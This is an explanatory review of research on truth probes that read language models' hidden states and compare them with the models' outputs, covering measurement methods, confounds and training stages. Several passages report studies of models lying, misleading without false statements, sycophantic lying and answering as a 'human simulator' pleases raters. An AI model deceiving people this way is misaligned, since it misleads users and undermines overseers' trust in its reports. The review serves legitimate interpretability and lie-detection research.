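# Internal truth signals and model outputs in base, chat and reasoning models

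## Background: hidden states, outputs and training stages

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it computes a list of numbers at each layer and turns the last list into a probability for every possible next word. The intermediate numbers often carry information about whether a statement is true, and a small classifier can sometimes recover the right answer from them when the model's output is wrong. Such an error differs from one caused by missing information and may need a different fix.

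In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers. The researchers had also trained a classifier on the model's internal numbers to judge whether a proposed answer is correct. It scored "Volvo Buses" highest, at 0.465, followed by "Volvo" at 0.080 and "BMW" at 0.024. The classifier's confidence was low, since even the top score was below half, but it ranked both correct answers above every wrong one.

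### From hidden states to words

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer rewrites the vector at every position, using only that vector and those at earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and token is a hidden state, which some papers call an activation. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates this with the fragment "Mike Trout plays for the". The hidden state over "plays" can depend on "Mike" and "Trout" but not on "for". Only the hidden state over the final "the" can depend on the whole fragment, which the model might use to predict "Angels".

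The prediction itself is simple. The model stores a weight vector w for every token in its vocabulary. If h is the final-layer hidden state at the last position, the probability that token v comes next is

P(v) = exp(wᵥ · h) / Σᵤ exp(wᵤ · h)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To write an answer, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it and runs again. The probability of a complete answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it.

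That formula has no term for truth. The output depends on h only through its products with the token vectors, and h can hold information that barely affects those products.

### Fitting a probe

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's hidden states. To train one for truth, researchers collect statements with known labels, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They run each statement through the model and save one hidden state, generally from a middle or late layer and from the end of the sentence, where it contains information from all the earlier words. They then train the probe on only these hidden states and labels, keeping the model's weights fixed.

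The simplest recipe needs no optimisation at all. Take the mean hidden state of the true statements, μ⁺, and subtract the mean hidden state of the false ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The vector θ points from the false cluster to the true one, and serves as an estimate of the truth direction. To score a new hidden state x, multiply it with θ and squash the result into the range from 0 to 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

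With equal numbers of true and false statements, subtracting the overall mean from x beforehand puts the 0.5 mark halfway between the two clusters.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) recommend this difference of means over the more common method, logistic regression, which searches for the weights that best separate the labels. If an unrelated feature lies along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its vector away from the truth direction to cancel the interference and classify statements better. The difference of means avoids this tilt as long as the unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark found that the two methods classify about equally well, but that the difference-of-means direction has more influence on the model's outputs, which matters for steering a model by adding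 the vector to its hidden states.

Marks and Tegmark also ran an experiment to find out which hidden states to read. They gave LLaMA-2-13B, a model from Meta, a prompt that ended with the claim that Toronto is in Canada and a request for a verdict, and saved the hidden states. Then they ran the model on the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto, swapped in one saved state at a time, and measured how far the verdict moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Some of the influential states were at the city's name, and some were at the end of the prompt, just before the verdict. Others were at the last word of the claim and its full stop, and the researchers looked for a truth signal in these.

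### The first truth probes

The search for such directions took off with Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses no labels. It turns each yes-no question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no, and fits a probe whose scores p⁺ and p⁻ for the pair minimise

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

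The left-hand term pushes the two scores to add up to one, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. The other term stops the probe from giving everything a score of 0.5. Across five models and ten datasets, the method reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. When wrongly answered questions were placed before the real one, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe on its hidden states held steady.

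For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) wrote 6,084 sentences on six topics, each labeled true or false. They trained a small neural network (not a linear probe) on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. When one of those models, OPT-6.7b, was prompted to judge the sentences itself, it did barely better than guessing.

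Within months, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt this classifier on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got similar results at first. But when they tested it on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy on scientific facts fell from 83% to 41% in the last layer, below chance. On their sentences, probes trained with contrast-consistent search satisfied the loss almost perfectly but were only 50% to 57% accurate, usually because they had learned to detect the word "not".

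Marks and Tegmark responded to this criticism by using short, uncontroversial sentences from fixed templates, including negations. They found that true and false sentences separate along a line, but how general that line is depends on the size of the model. In LLaMA-2-13B, statements that one number is larger than another separate in the opposite direction from statements that one is smaller, while in the 70B version both separate in the same direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) find truth directions of varying generality in the same model. Their probes generalize across most kinds of truth but fail on sycophantic lying, in which the false statement agrees with what the user believes.

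### Truth and assertability

A probe that works on negated statements may still be tracking something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties it could be tracking, including "true and socially acceptable to assert" and "true and commonly believed". The general worry is that the probe tracks assertability, meaning whether a speaker, user or rater would say or accept a statement, regardless of whether it is true.

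Ordinary training data can hardly separate truth from common belief, because researchers need statements whose labels nobody disputes, and people readily assert those statements. Occasionally a label follows common belief rather than truth, and a probe for common belief will then predict it better than a probe for truth. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the sentence that humans have five senses, which is commonly believed but not clearly true.

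Training a probe without labels does not solve this problem. The probability that a claim is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also equals one, so a probe for that mixed property passes the consistency test as well as a probe for truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the test, and showed in experiments that such methods pick up whichever feature is most prominent. They expect that distinguishing a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating will remain hard.

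Marks and Tegmark ruled out one alternative explanation, that a probe detects probable text rather than truth. Among their negated sentences, true ones tend to be improbable. The correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns is −0.63 for sentences about cities and −0.89 for sentences about Spanish words. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. A probe that works on these sentences therefore cannot be relying on probability alone. It could still be detecting assertability, since hardly anyone would accept that Paris is not in France, even though "France" is a predictable last word.

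Distinguishing endorsement from truth requires false statements that people accept. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares false statements that people of an earlier era believed with statements that they would also have considered false. The direction that separates these two groups is nearly at right angles to the truth direction. This is decent evidence that a model can represent endorsement and truth separately, though the paper notes that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

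### What each training stage rewards

Which property a model has reason to represent, and which it has reason to output, depends on what its training pays for.

Pretraining comes first and produces a base model. Training on enormous amounts of text adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of each token that comes next, so it rewards likely text. Azaria and Mitchell explain why distinguishing true statements from false ones should still improve prediction. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text will often go on to call this an old misconception, while after the true version it is more likely to turn to the other planets. But the model is also trained to predict text that repeats popular errors, and Burns and colleagues warn that imitation reproduces human mistakes. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that pretrained models encode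 as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data, which matches the truth on most simple facts but may not on common misconceptions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same objective but applies it to example responses to instructions. The model learns to reproduce these responses, so SFT trains it to make true statements only to the extent that the responses are accurate.

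Preference tuning trains a model to give responses that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well with the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. These two stages produce a chat model. Raters prefer true answers when they can recognise them, so there is some pressure towards truth, but only on questions where raters can tell which answer is true. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites a distinction that Christiano and colleagues drew in 2021 between a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence.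 Both earn the same reward wherever the judge is right. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) regard the simulator's behaviour, giving answers that humans would evaluate as true, as a natural outcome of training for honesty.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and receives a reward if the final answer passes. A persuasive wrong answer gets no reward, so this training stage puts the most direct pressure on the model to be correct. However, RLVR covers only questions that a program can check, and the basic form of the reward ignores whether the written reasoning is sound. Many reasoning models instead learn by distillation,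 which trains them to imitate the chains of thought of a stronger reasoning model, including its mistakes unless the developer filters them out.

### Three readings of a gap

When a probe favours the right answer but the model outputs a wrong one, the mismatch could come from a lie, a failure to use stored information, or an artefact of the probe.

Calling a model's false answer a lie implies that the model represents the answer as false but outputs it anyway, because something in the prompt or the training favours the falsehood. At a minimum, this would require a probe to be confidently right while the output is confidently wrong. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) looked for such cases in two small base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They were rare on general yes-no questions and science exam questions, and appeared in large numbers only on a set of crowdsourced claims,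 where the probes also made many errors. Both models are old and had no preference tuning, so the result is weak evidence about chat models.

Newer tests also show how hard it is to prove that a model is lying. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 reasoning models whose hidden beliefs could be confirmed in their chains of thought. Probes that had caught lies made on instruction were much less accurate on these models. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models reliably mislead without stating anything false, so deception does not always involve a gap between what a model believes and what it says.

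A model can fail to use stored information without having a motive. Azaria and Mitchell describe three ways this can happen. First, a model commits to each token as it writes, so a plausible early word may leave no true way to finish the sentence. After writing that the town of Tiztoutine is in "the republic of", it cannot continue with Morocco, which is a kingdom, and writes "Niger". Second, the probability of the right answer may be spread over many phrasings, so that a single wrong phrasing is more likely than any one of them. Third, random sampling may select a bad word. Neither spreading nor sampling explains the Volvo case, because "BMW" was by far the most likely answer and the correct phrasings had a combined probability of little more than 0.01. A strong association between "B58" and the engine seems the better guess.

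Liu and colleagues found evidence that probes and outputs use partly different information. On the science questions, GPT-J's output was right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two was right 90.5% of the time.

The probe may also create the gap itself, because it learns from labelled examples of the task, while the model usually answers without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of data, its output beat the probe by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 on the crowdsourced claims, but lost by 1.7 on the yes-no questions. Much of the probe's original advantage was in calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that common linear classifiers do not capture reliable truth directions at all.

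Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the underlying problem with an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. A nephew who reverses every tip will forecast well, and his forecasts will depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not the uncle's opinions. Following the philosopher Harding, they hold that a pattern in the hidden states represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it can be mistaken. Probe accuracy measures only whether the pattern carries the information. Interventions such as swapping or adding hidden states can test whether the model uses it.

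The three readings also lead to different predictions. An artefact should break down when the statements change form, as the early probes did on negations. A lie should appear when the model has an incentive to state the falsehood and disappear when that incentive is removed. A retrieval failure should ease when the model only has to judge an answer it is shown. This partly happened in the Volvo case, where Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" a 0.980 probability of being correct but gave "BMW Group" the same probability.

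## How the gap between signal and output is measured

Comparing what a probe recovers with what a model outputs requires a scale that applies to both. Gekhman and colleagues, who reported the Volvo case, score how well a model ranks many candidate answers. The accuracy of the model's single answer would be a poor measure, because that answer can change with the phrasing of the question or the method of picking tokens.

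### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

For each question, collect a pool of plausible answers, some correct and some wrong, and count different phrasings as different answers. Then pair every correct answer with every wrong one. For any rule S that gives each answer a number,

K(S) = (pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (all pairs)

Suppose the question is where the Empire State Building stands. The pool has two correct answers, "NYC" and "New York City", and three wrong ones, "Chicago", "Boston" and "Paris", which makes six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. A score based on the model's output might rank them in the order Chicago, NYC, Boston, New York City, Paris. "NYC" ranks above two wrong answers and "New York City" above one, so K is 3/6, or 0.50. A probe might produce the order NYC, Chicago, New York City, Boston, Paris. That order gets five pairs right,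 so K is 5/6, or 0.83. The relative gap is the difference divided by the output's score, which is (5/6 − 3/6) / (3/6), or 67%.

Gekhman and colleagues compute K with three external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities, and one internal score. The first external score is the probability of generating the answer, and the second is that probability corrected for length. For the third, P(True), they show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and take the probability of the reply "correct". The internal score comes from a linear probe on the hidden states for the question and answer together. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the probe's average K is higher than that of every external score by a statistically significant margin. On the Volvo question, K was 0.375, 0.25 and 0.625 for the three external scores and 1 for the probe.

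K resembles AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But researchers usually calculate AUROC over a whole dataset, so it can be high just because the score picks out questions that the model tends to get right. K compares only answers to the same question, so it better tests whether the hidden states identify the right answer.

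The study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, chosen because they are hard to guess and have one clear answer. The researchers tested the chat models Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if it was missing, which happened for 64% of questions. A different model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged which answers were correct, because exact string matching recognises only 19% to 40% of correct answers, depending on the type of question.

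The probe beat every external score for all three models on all four types of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 57% for Gemma to 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, and Llama's gap was small largely because P(True) worked well on that model. Llama's other two external scores trailed the probe by much more, so even within one model, the size of the gap depends heavily on which external score the researcher picks.

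For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the model never produced the true answer, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong candidate. Some of these cases will be luck, since even random scores sometimes put the true answer on top. What the model can generate also limits the practical gain. Always taking the model's most likely next token gives 21.2% accuracy. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raises that only to 23.7%, or to 32.0% when the true answer is added to the pool.

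### Error detection before the pairwise measure

Five months earlier, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) had studied a simpler task, using a probe to predict whether a model's written answer is right. Across four models and ten datasets, the probe's success depended heavily on which token it read. In a reply such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal is strongest at "Hartford", the answer itself, and weaker at the end of the reply, where earlier studies had usually measured it.

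The table gives their AUROC for two chat models on three datasets: trivia questions, mathematics, and Winobias, which tests who a pronoun refers to in sentences that invite a gender stereotype. The output column shows the best result among the probability-based scores and P(True).

| Model and dataset | Best output score | Probe at end of question | Probe at the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
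| Mistral-7B, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The probe at the answer scores highest in every row, though on trivia with Llama the margin is only 0.04. The probe at the end of the question (middle column) is applied before the model has written anything, so it can only predict whether the model will get the question right. It still matches or beats the best output score in four of the six rows. Part of what an error detector picks up is therefore how hard the question is for the model, which raises AUROC over a whole dataset but not K.

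Orgad and colleagues also used their probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question, so the probe could not benefit from differences in difficulty between questions. Accuracy improved most, in some cases by 30 to 40 points, on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer across its samples. They concluded that a model may encode the correct answer and still consistently generate a wrong one. However, a probe trained on one dataset rarely outperformed the output probabilities on another, except when the two tasks needed similar skills. This was early evidence against a single truth signal that covers every task.

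### A wrong top choice does not mean lost information

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) shows why such results do not establish that information is present in the hidden states but missing from the output.

A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each candidate answer from its final hidden state, and its answer is the candidate with the highest logit. Write Z for the correct answer, R for the final hidden state, S for the list of logits and Ẑ for the model's choice. Each is computable from the one before it in the chain R → S → Ẑ, and computation cannot add information about Z. Therefore

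H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

where H is entropy, the uncertainty about Z that remains once the other quantity is known. The information that the logits lack is H(Z | S) − H(Z | R), the difference between the first two terms. A researcher who compares a probe with the model's answer is looking at the first and last terms, and a large difference between those may arise entirely in the step from S to Ẑ.

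The counterexample has two classes. Let the correct class Z be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the final hidden state equal Z. The logit for class 0 is always 0, and the logit for class 1 is Z − 2, which is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1. The model therefore always picks class 0 and is wrong whenever Z is 1, while a probe on the hidden state is right on every one of these errors. But Z can also be recovered exactly from the class 1 logit, so the model loses the information only when it takes the maximum.

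Researchers often infer from a probe's success that a model has an answer it doesn't use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for instance, a probe on the final layer recovered the correct candidate on 73.9% of the trials where the model chose a wrong one, about 37 times the chance rate. The paper takes this as support for the hypothesis that the answer is "present but not used". That hypothesis may be right, but a decoder applied to the logits might have recovered the answer just as often.

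The proper test is to train two decoders on the same trials, one on the hidden state and one on the logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with Pythia-1.4B, a base model with released checkpoints from throughout its training. The prompt assigns tasks to six named entities, adds distracting words, and asks for one entity's task, with 25 candidate answers, so the test does not involve stored facts. Ravulapalli and Chadha used different prompt templates for training, validation and testing, and measured log loss, which penalises a decoder for giving the right answer a low probability.

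At the final checkpoint, on the 193 test trials where the model's answer was wrong, the logit decoder's log loss was 0.007 lower than the hidden-state decoder's (95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162), so the hidden state had no detectable advantage. At an early checkpoint, the logit decoder's loss was clearly lower. Since the logits cannot contain more information than the hidden state they are computed from, this gap can only reflect the difficulty of fitting a decoder to the larger hidden state.

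This is weak evidence that the logits retain everything, because each decoder had only 20 training examples per class and had to handle an unfamiliar template. On the late errors, the state decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the logit decoder 18.1%, compared with 16.7% for picking one of the six listed tasks at random. Decoders this close to chance would differ little even if the logits had lost information. In a separate run on the same model, a better-trained probe at a fixed layer recovered the right task on 95.3% of failed trials, but that run had no matching logit decoder. A test of six models that had to track a variable through Python programs is more informative. When these models gave a wrong value, a probe could often recover the right one, but it never beat the models' own logits.

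The argument also applies to Gekhman and colleagues, but less strongly, because they compare the probe with graded scores as well as the model's top choice. Their definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but they tested only three fixed formulas. A decoder trained on the output probabilities would also count as external, and adding one could only narrow the gap. It would also make the comparison fairer, since only the probe was trained on labelled questions (2,000 of them).

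### Misplaced thresholds

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) report a real case that looks much like the counterexample. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small chat model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half did, and each of the others contained one altered detail. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on the model's hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures that were not in the probe's training data.

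The margin, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. Valid conclusions usually had higher margins, but every margin was above zero, so the answer was always YES. Moving the threshold, a single number fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect because they shifted the margins so that they centred on zero.

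The probe's advantage nearly vanished in larger models. The probe reached 0.989 and the margin 0.979 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.989 and 0.980 for the 8B version. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the logits. That holds for their logic task, but it is too broad a conclusion about the results of Gekhman and colleagues. K depends only on the order of the answers, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Gekhman and colleagues also found that their probe beat P(True), which itself ranks answers by a margin between two tokens.

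The choice of tokens may still matter. When Villuri and colleagues asked for arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, the 4B model's margin was almost perfectly reversed in one arrangement, with an AUROC of 0.03, which no change of threshold can correct. The P(True) prompt of Gekhman and colleagues also asks for a letter, "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect, so some of their 40% could come from models that link the letters poorly to their meanings.

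*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) found that the logits of vision-language models can hold much more information than the answer expresses. The researchers showed three models an image and asked whether it contained a certain object. The logits for "yes" and "no" mostly carried information relevant to the answer. But a probe given more of the top logits could also predict properties not mentioned in the question, such as the object's size and material. An output comparison that uses only the chosen word, or only two logits, can therefore miss much of the information in the logits.

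Liu and colleagues offered a related account in 2023. They sorted disagreements between the probe and the output by how confident each was. Most disagreements fit one of two patterns. In what they call confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure, so the probe's better calibration helps it. In heterogeneity, the probe and the output do better on different sets of questions.

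The main exception was the set of crowdsourced claims, where GPT-J's output was right 50.4% of the time and the probe 71.0%. A misplaced threshold would also produce chance-level output. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template for each experiment and thought a better one would probably have changed the pattern, especially on these claims.

### Cues that do not require the model's own hidden states

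A probe can also succeed by picking up information that is already visible in the text. Villuri and colleagues found this when models wrote out conclusions instead of judging them. For the 4B model, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of at least 0.947, while probes on the hidden states reached at most 0.837. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which can be recognized from the text alone.

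*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case. A probe choosing among four sampled answers picked a correct one for 34 of 39 questions, compared with 23 expected from random choice. But a selector that used only surface features, such as length and whether the answer had a final line, picked a correct one for 35. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length is the obvious cue, since it predicts better than chance whether a model's code will work. The paper therefore removes the part of each hidden-state dimension that prompt length can explain linearly, and also checks how well length alone predicts success.

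A stricter control replaces the model's hidden states with those of another model. If a probe on Llama's hidden states predicts Gemma's errors as well as a probe on Gemma's own, the signal reflects the question rather than anything specific to Gemma. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using three sets of factual questions and two of math problems. The probes used only hidden states from the question, before the model began to answer.

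On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no general advantage. This could be because hidden states contain no model-specific information about correctness, or because the models tend to succeed and fail together. Any two models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that detects whether Llama will be right also predicts fairly well whether Gemma will be. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

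On these questions, a model's own hidden states did better than other models' hidden states in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by about 5%. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, as expected if it came from each model's recall of facts. In mathematics, a model's own hidden states had no advantage even on the disagreements, and on one dataset the other models' hidden states usually did better.

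The advantage on factual questions is real but small. In a version of the test that included the larger Qwen-3-32B among the outside models, it was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers. Selecting questions on which the models disagree may exaggerate it. If Llama's hidden states carry some information about whether Llama is right, that information is misleading about the other model whenever only one of the two is right. The same bias would make the lack of an advantage in mathematics more striking, because it favours finding one.

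Much of the signal seems to be familiarity with the topic. When Ashuach and colleagues gave the model only the names and nouns from each question, probes on the factual datasets kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance. But all of these probes predict whether a model will succeed on a question, so they don't show how well its hidden states rank several answers to the same question, which is what K measures. A version of the control that gave another model the same candidate answers would test for hidden knowledge more directly.

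### Recall or truth

Even a signal specific to one model may not track truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored associations. For example, Barack Obama's name often occurs near "Chicago" in training text. This association helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but it may also lead the model to write that he was born in Chicago. A probe will have trouble distinguishing the true answer from the false one if the same process produces both.

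In one study, researchers gave 12,293 factual prompts to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B and divided the wrong answers into two groups. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the output changed. They classed an error as associated with the subject if the output changed more than it did for the average correct answer, and as unassociated if it changed less. An unassociated error usually meant that the model had little stored about the subject and was guessing.

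For LLaMA, a probe on the last token separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. The figures for Mistral were 0.92 and 0.63. Most errors were unassociated (7,381 against 1,406 associated for LLaMA), so a probe tested on a random mixture will score well while failing on associated errors, which matter most for this argument. Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects.

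The objection is strong against error detectors, but 0.69 is well above chance. The probability of the answer scored only 0.49 on the same errors. The hidden states therefore contain some information about correctness beyond recall and output confidence, at least in a form that a probe trained on such errors can use.

Gekhman and colleagues had a similar concern when designing their probe. If researchers label whatever a model generates, the correct answers mostly come from questions it can answer and the wrong ones from questions it cannot, so the probe may learn to recognise which questions the model can answer. To prevent this, they trained mainly on questions that the model answered correctly. They paired the model's own correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question, obtained by sampling more randomly. The probe therefore had to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones within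 the same question. Its success on the Volvo question, where "BMW" looks like an associated error, is consistent with this, but it is a single case.

None of these controls separates truth from assertability, because the reference answers come from Wikidata and are also the ones that people would accept.

### What to hold fixed when comparing training stages

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models, all of them chat models, so their 40% figure doesn't show whether post-training widened or narrowed the gap. Differences found between a base model and its chat and reasoning versions can easily come from how the gap is measured.

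The prompt template is the hardest thing to hold fixed, because a chat model expects markers around each turn of a conversation and a base model does not. Villuri and colleagues had this problem with Qwen3-0.6B. The base version already leaned heavily towards YES and had a margin AUROC of 0.91 in its own format. The chat version reached 0.887 with its chat template but only 0.60 with the base model's prompt. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have either barely affected the margin or badly damaged it, depending on the template. The switch did not affect the 4B chat model, which had an AUROC of 0.981 under the base prompt.

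Base models can show a gap simply because the format does not suit them. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares models' implicit grammatical knowledge with what they can express in chat format. It finds a gap in base models and uses that gap as the baseline for the post-trained ones. Languages with a larger gap before post-training tend to have a larger gap afterwards (correlation 0.60). The safest design tests every stage in both formats and reports all the results. If a difference between stages appears in only one format, the format is the more likely cause.

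Probe data should consist of the same questions and candidate answers at every stage. If each model supplies its own answers, the probe data will contain different surface cues, for example because a chat model writes complete sentences and a base model trails off. Comparing only the questions each model gets wrong has a similar flaw, because a better model gets fewer questions wrong, and the sets of questions differ. The training method of Gekhman and colleagues, which selects questions the model answers correctly, would also select different questions at each stage unless researchers kept only those that all versions get right. Researchers also need to report whether the probe is frozen, meaning trained on one checkpoint and applied unchanged to the others, or refitted at each. A frozen probe can lose accuracy because the truth direction has moved, even if the model still encodes all the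 information.

The choice of layer can also favour one stage. The best layer may differ between a base model and its chat version, so using the same layer for both could penalise one of them, while picking whichever layer scores best on the test data inflates every result. The rule for choosing the layer should stay the same across models. Villuri and colleagues chose the layer using only training data, separately for each group of problems they held out, and got layer 18 all 30 times for the 0.6B model. Ravulapalli and Chadha discarded an earlier plot because they had chosen its layers by test accuracy. They also found that, during pretraining, probe accuracy at the best layer of Pythia-1.4B came to exceed accuracy at the final layer by up to 0.317, so a study that reads only the final layer could report a very different trend.

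Finally, gaps can be compared only if the outputs are scored the same way. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) compares a probe for the right answer with the model's prediction, while Gekhman and colleagues use probabilities and P(True), so the sizes of their gaps are not comparable. P(True) relies on following an instruction, which chat models are trained to do, so it may make a base model's gap look larger than its answer probabilities would. Scores also depend on whether the model answers in free text. Qwen3-8B scored 84.8% on the logic task when it could write anything and 94.3% when it had to choose between YES and NO, mainly because 113 of its 1,200 free replies contained neither word.

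Relative gaps can also distort comparisons between training stages, because they depend on the output's score. In the Empire State Building example, K was 0.50 for the output and 0.83 for the probe, a relative gap of 67%. If post-training raised both scores by 0.10, the difference would still be 0.33, but the relative gap would fall to about 55%. A study that compares stages should therefore report the probe's score and the output's score separately, along with any percentage.

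## Base models: how the truth signal forms in pretraining

Pretraining only trains a model to predict text, so a truth signal should form only if it makes later tokens easier to predict. In Azaria and Mitchell's example, it can help when a text says the sun orbits the Earth and then comments on that falsehood. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* proposes a more general explanation, the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely on a page that calls the moon landing a hoax than in an encyclopedia. A model that represents the hoax claim as false can therefore better predict the next claim.

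The researchers looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which human annotators had labeled the factuality of events. Among events with a definite label, about 2.1% were labeled "certainly false". Two events from the same article both had this label 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if such events were scattered at random. This is weak support because the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports that a merger fell through counts as containing a "false" event. The news data therefore mostly show that denials cluster, though the hypothesis is still plausible because some writers are more reliable than others.

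### A one-layer model of truth

To find out whether co-occurrence alone can produce a truth signal, the researchers invented a language with no other clue to truth. Each text has four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes, as in "France Paris Spain Madrid". Every subject x has exactly one right attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are right; otherwise both are random. No token is more common in false texts than in true ones, so the model cannot recognise an unreliable writer by style, which is how some earlier accounts of truthfulness in language models had assumed it would.

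A model that has memorised g but ignores whether y was right can only bet on g(x′) with confidence ρ. A model that checks y against g(x) can tell which kind of text it is in. When there are many attributes, checking lowers the average loss on y′ by

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. The saving is a full bit when half the texts are false and only 0.08 bits when 1% are. Rare falsehoods therefore give training a weak reason to build a truth signal, but still a reason.

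The simplest version of the model has one layer. At each position, it applies a learned matrix W to every token so far, averages the results, adds the average to the current token's own vector, and rescales the sum to a fixed length. Write e(x) for the vector that represents token x as an input, and u(y) for the direction that raises the score of y as the next token. All these vectors are at right angles to each other. Leaving out position terms and setting all coefficients to 1, training leads to a W that acts as follows:

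W e(x) = u(g(x)) − e(x)

W e(y) = e(g⁻¹(y)) − u(y)

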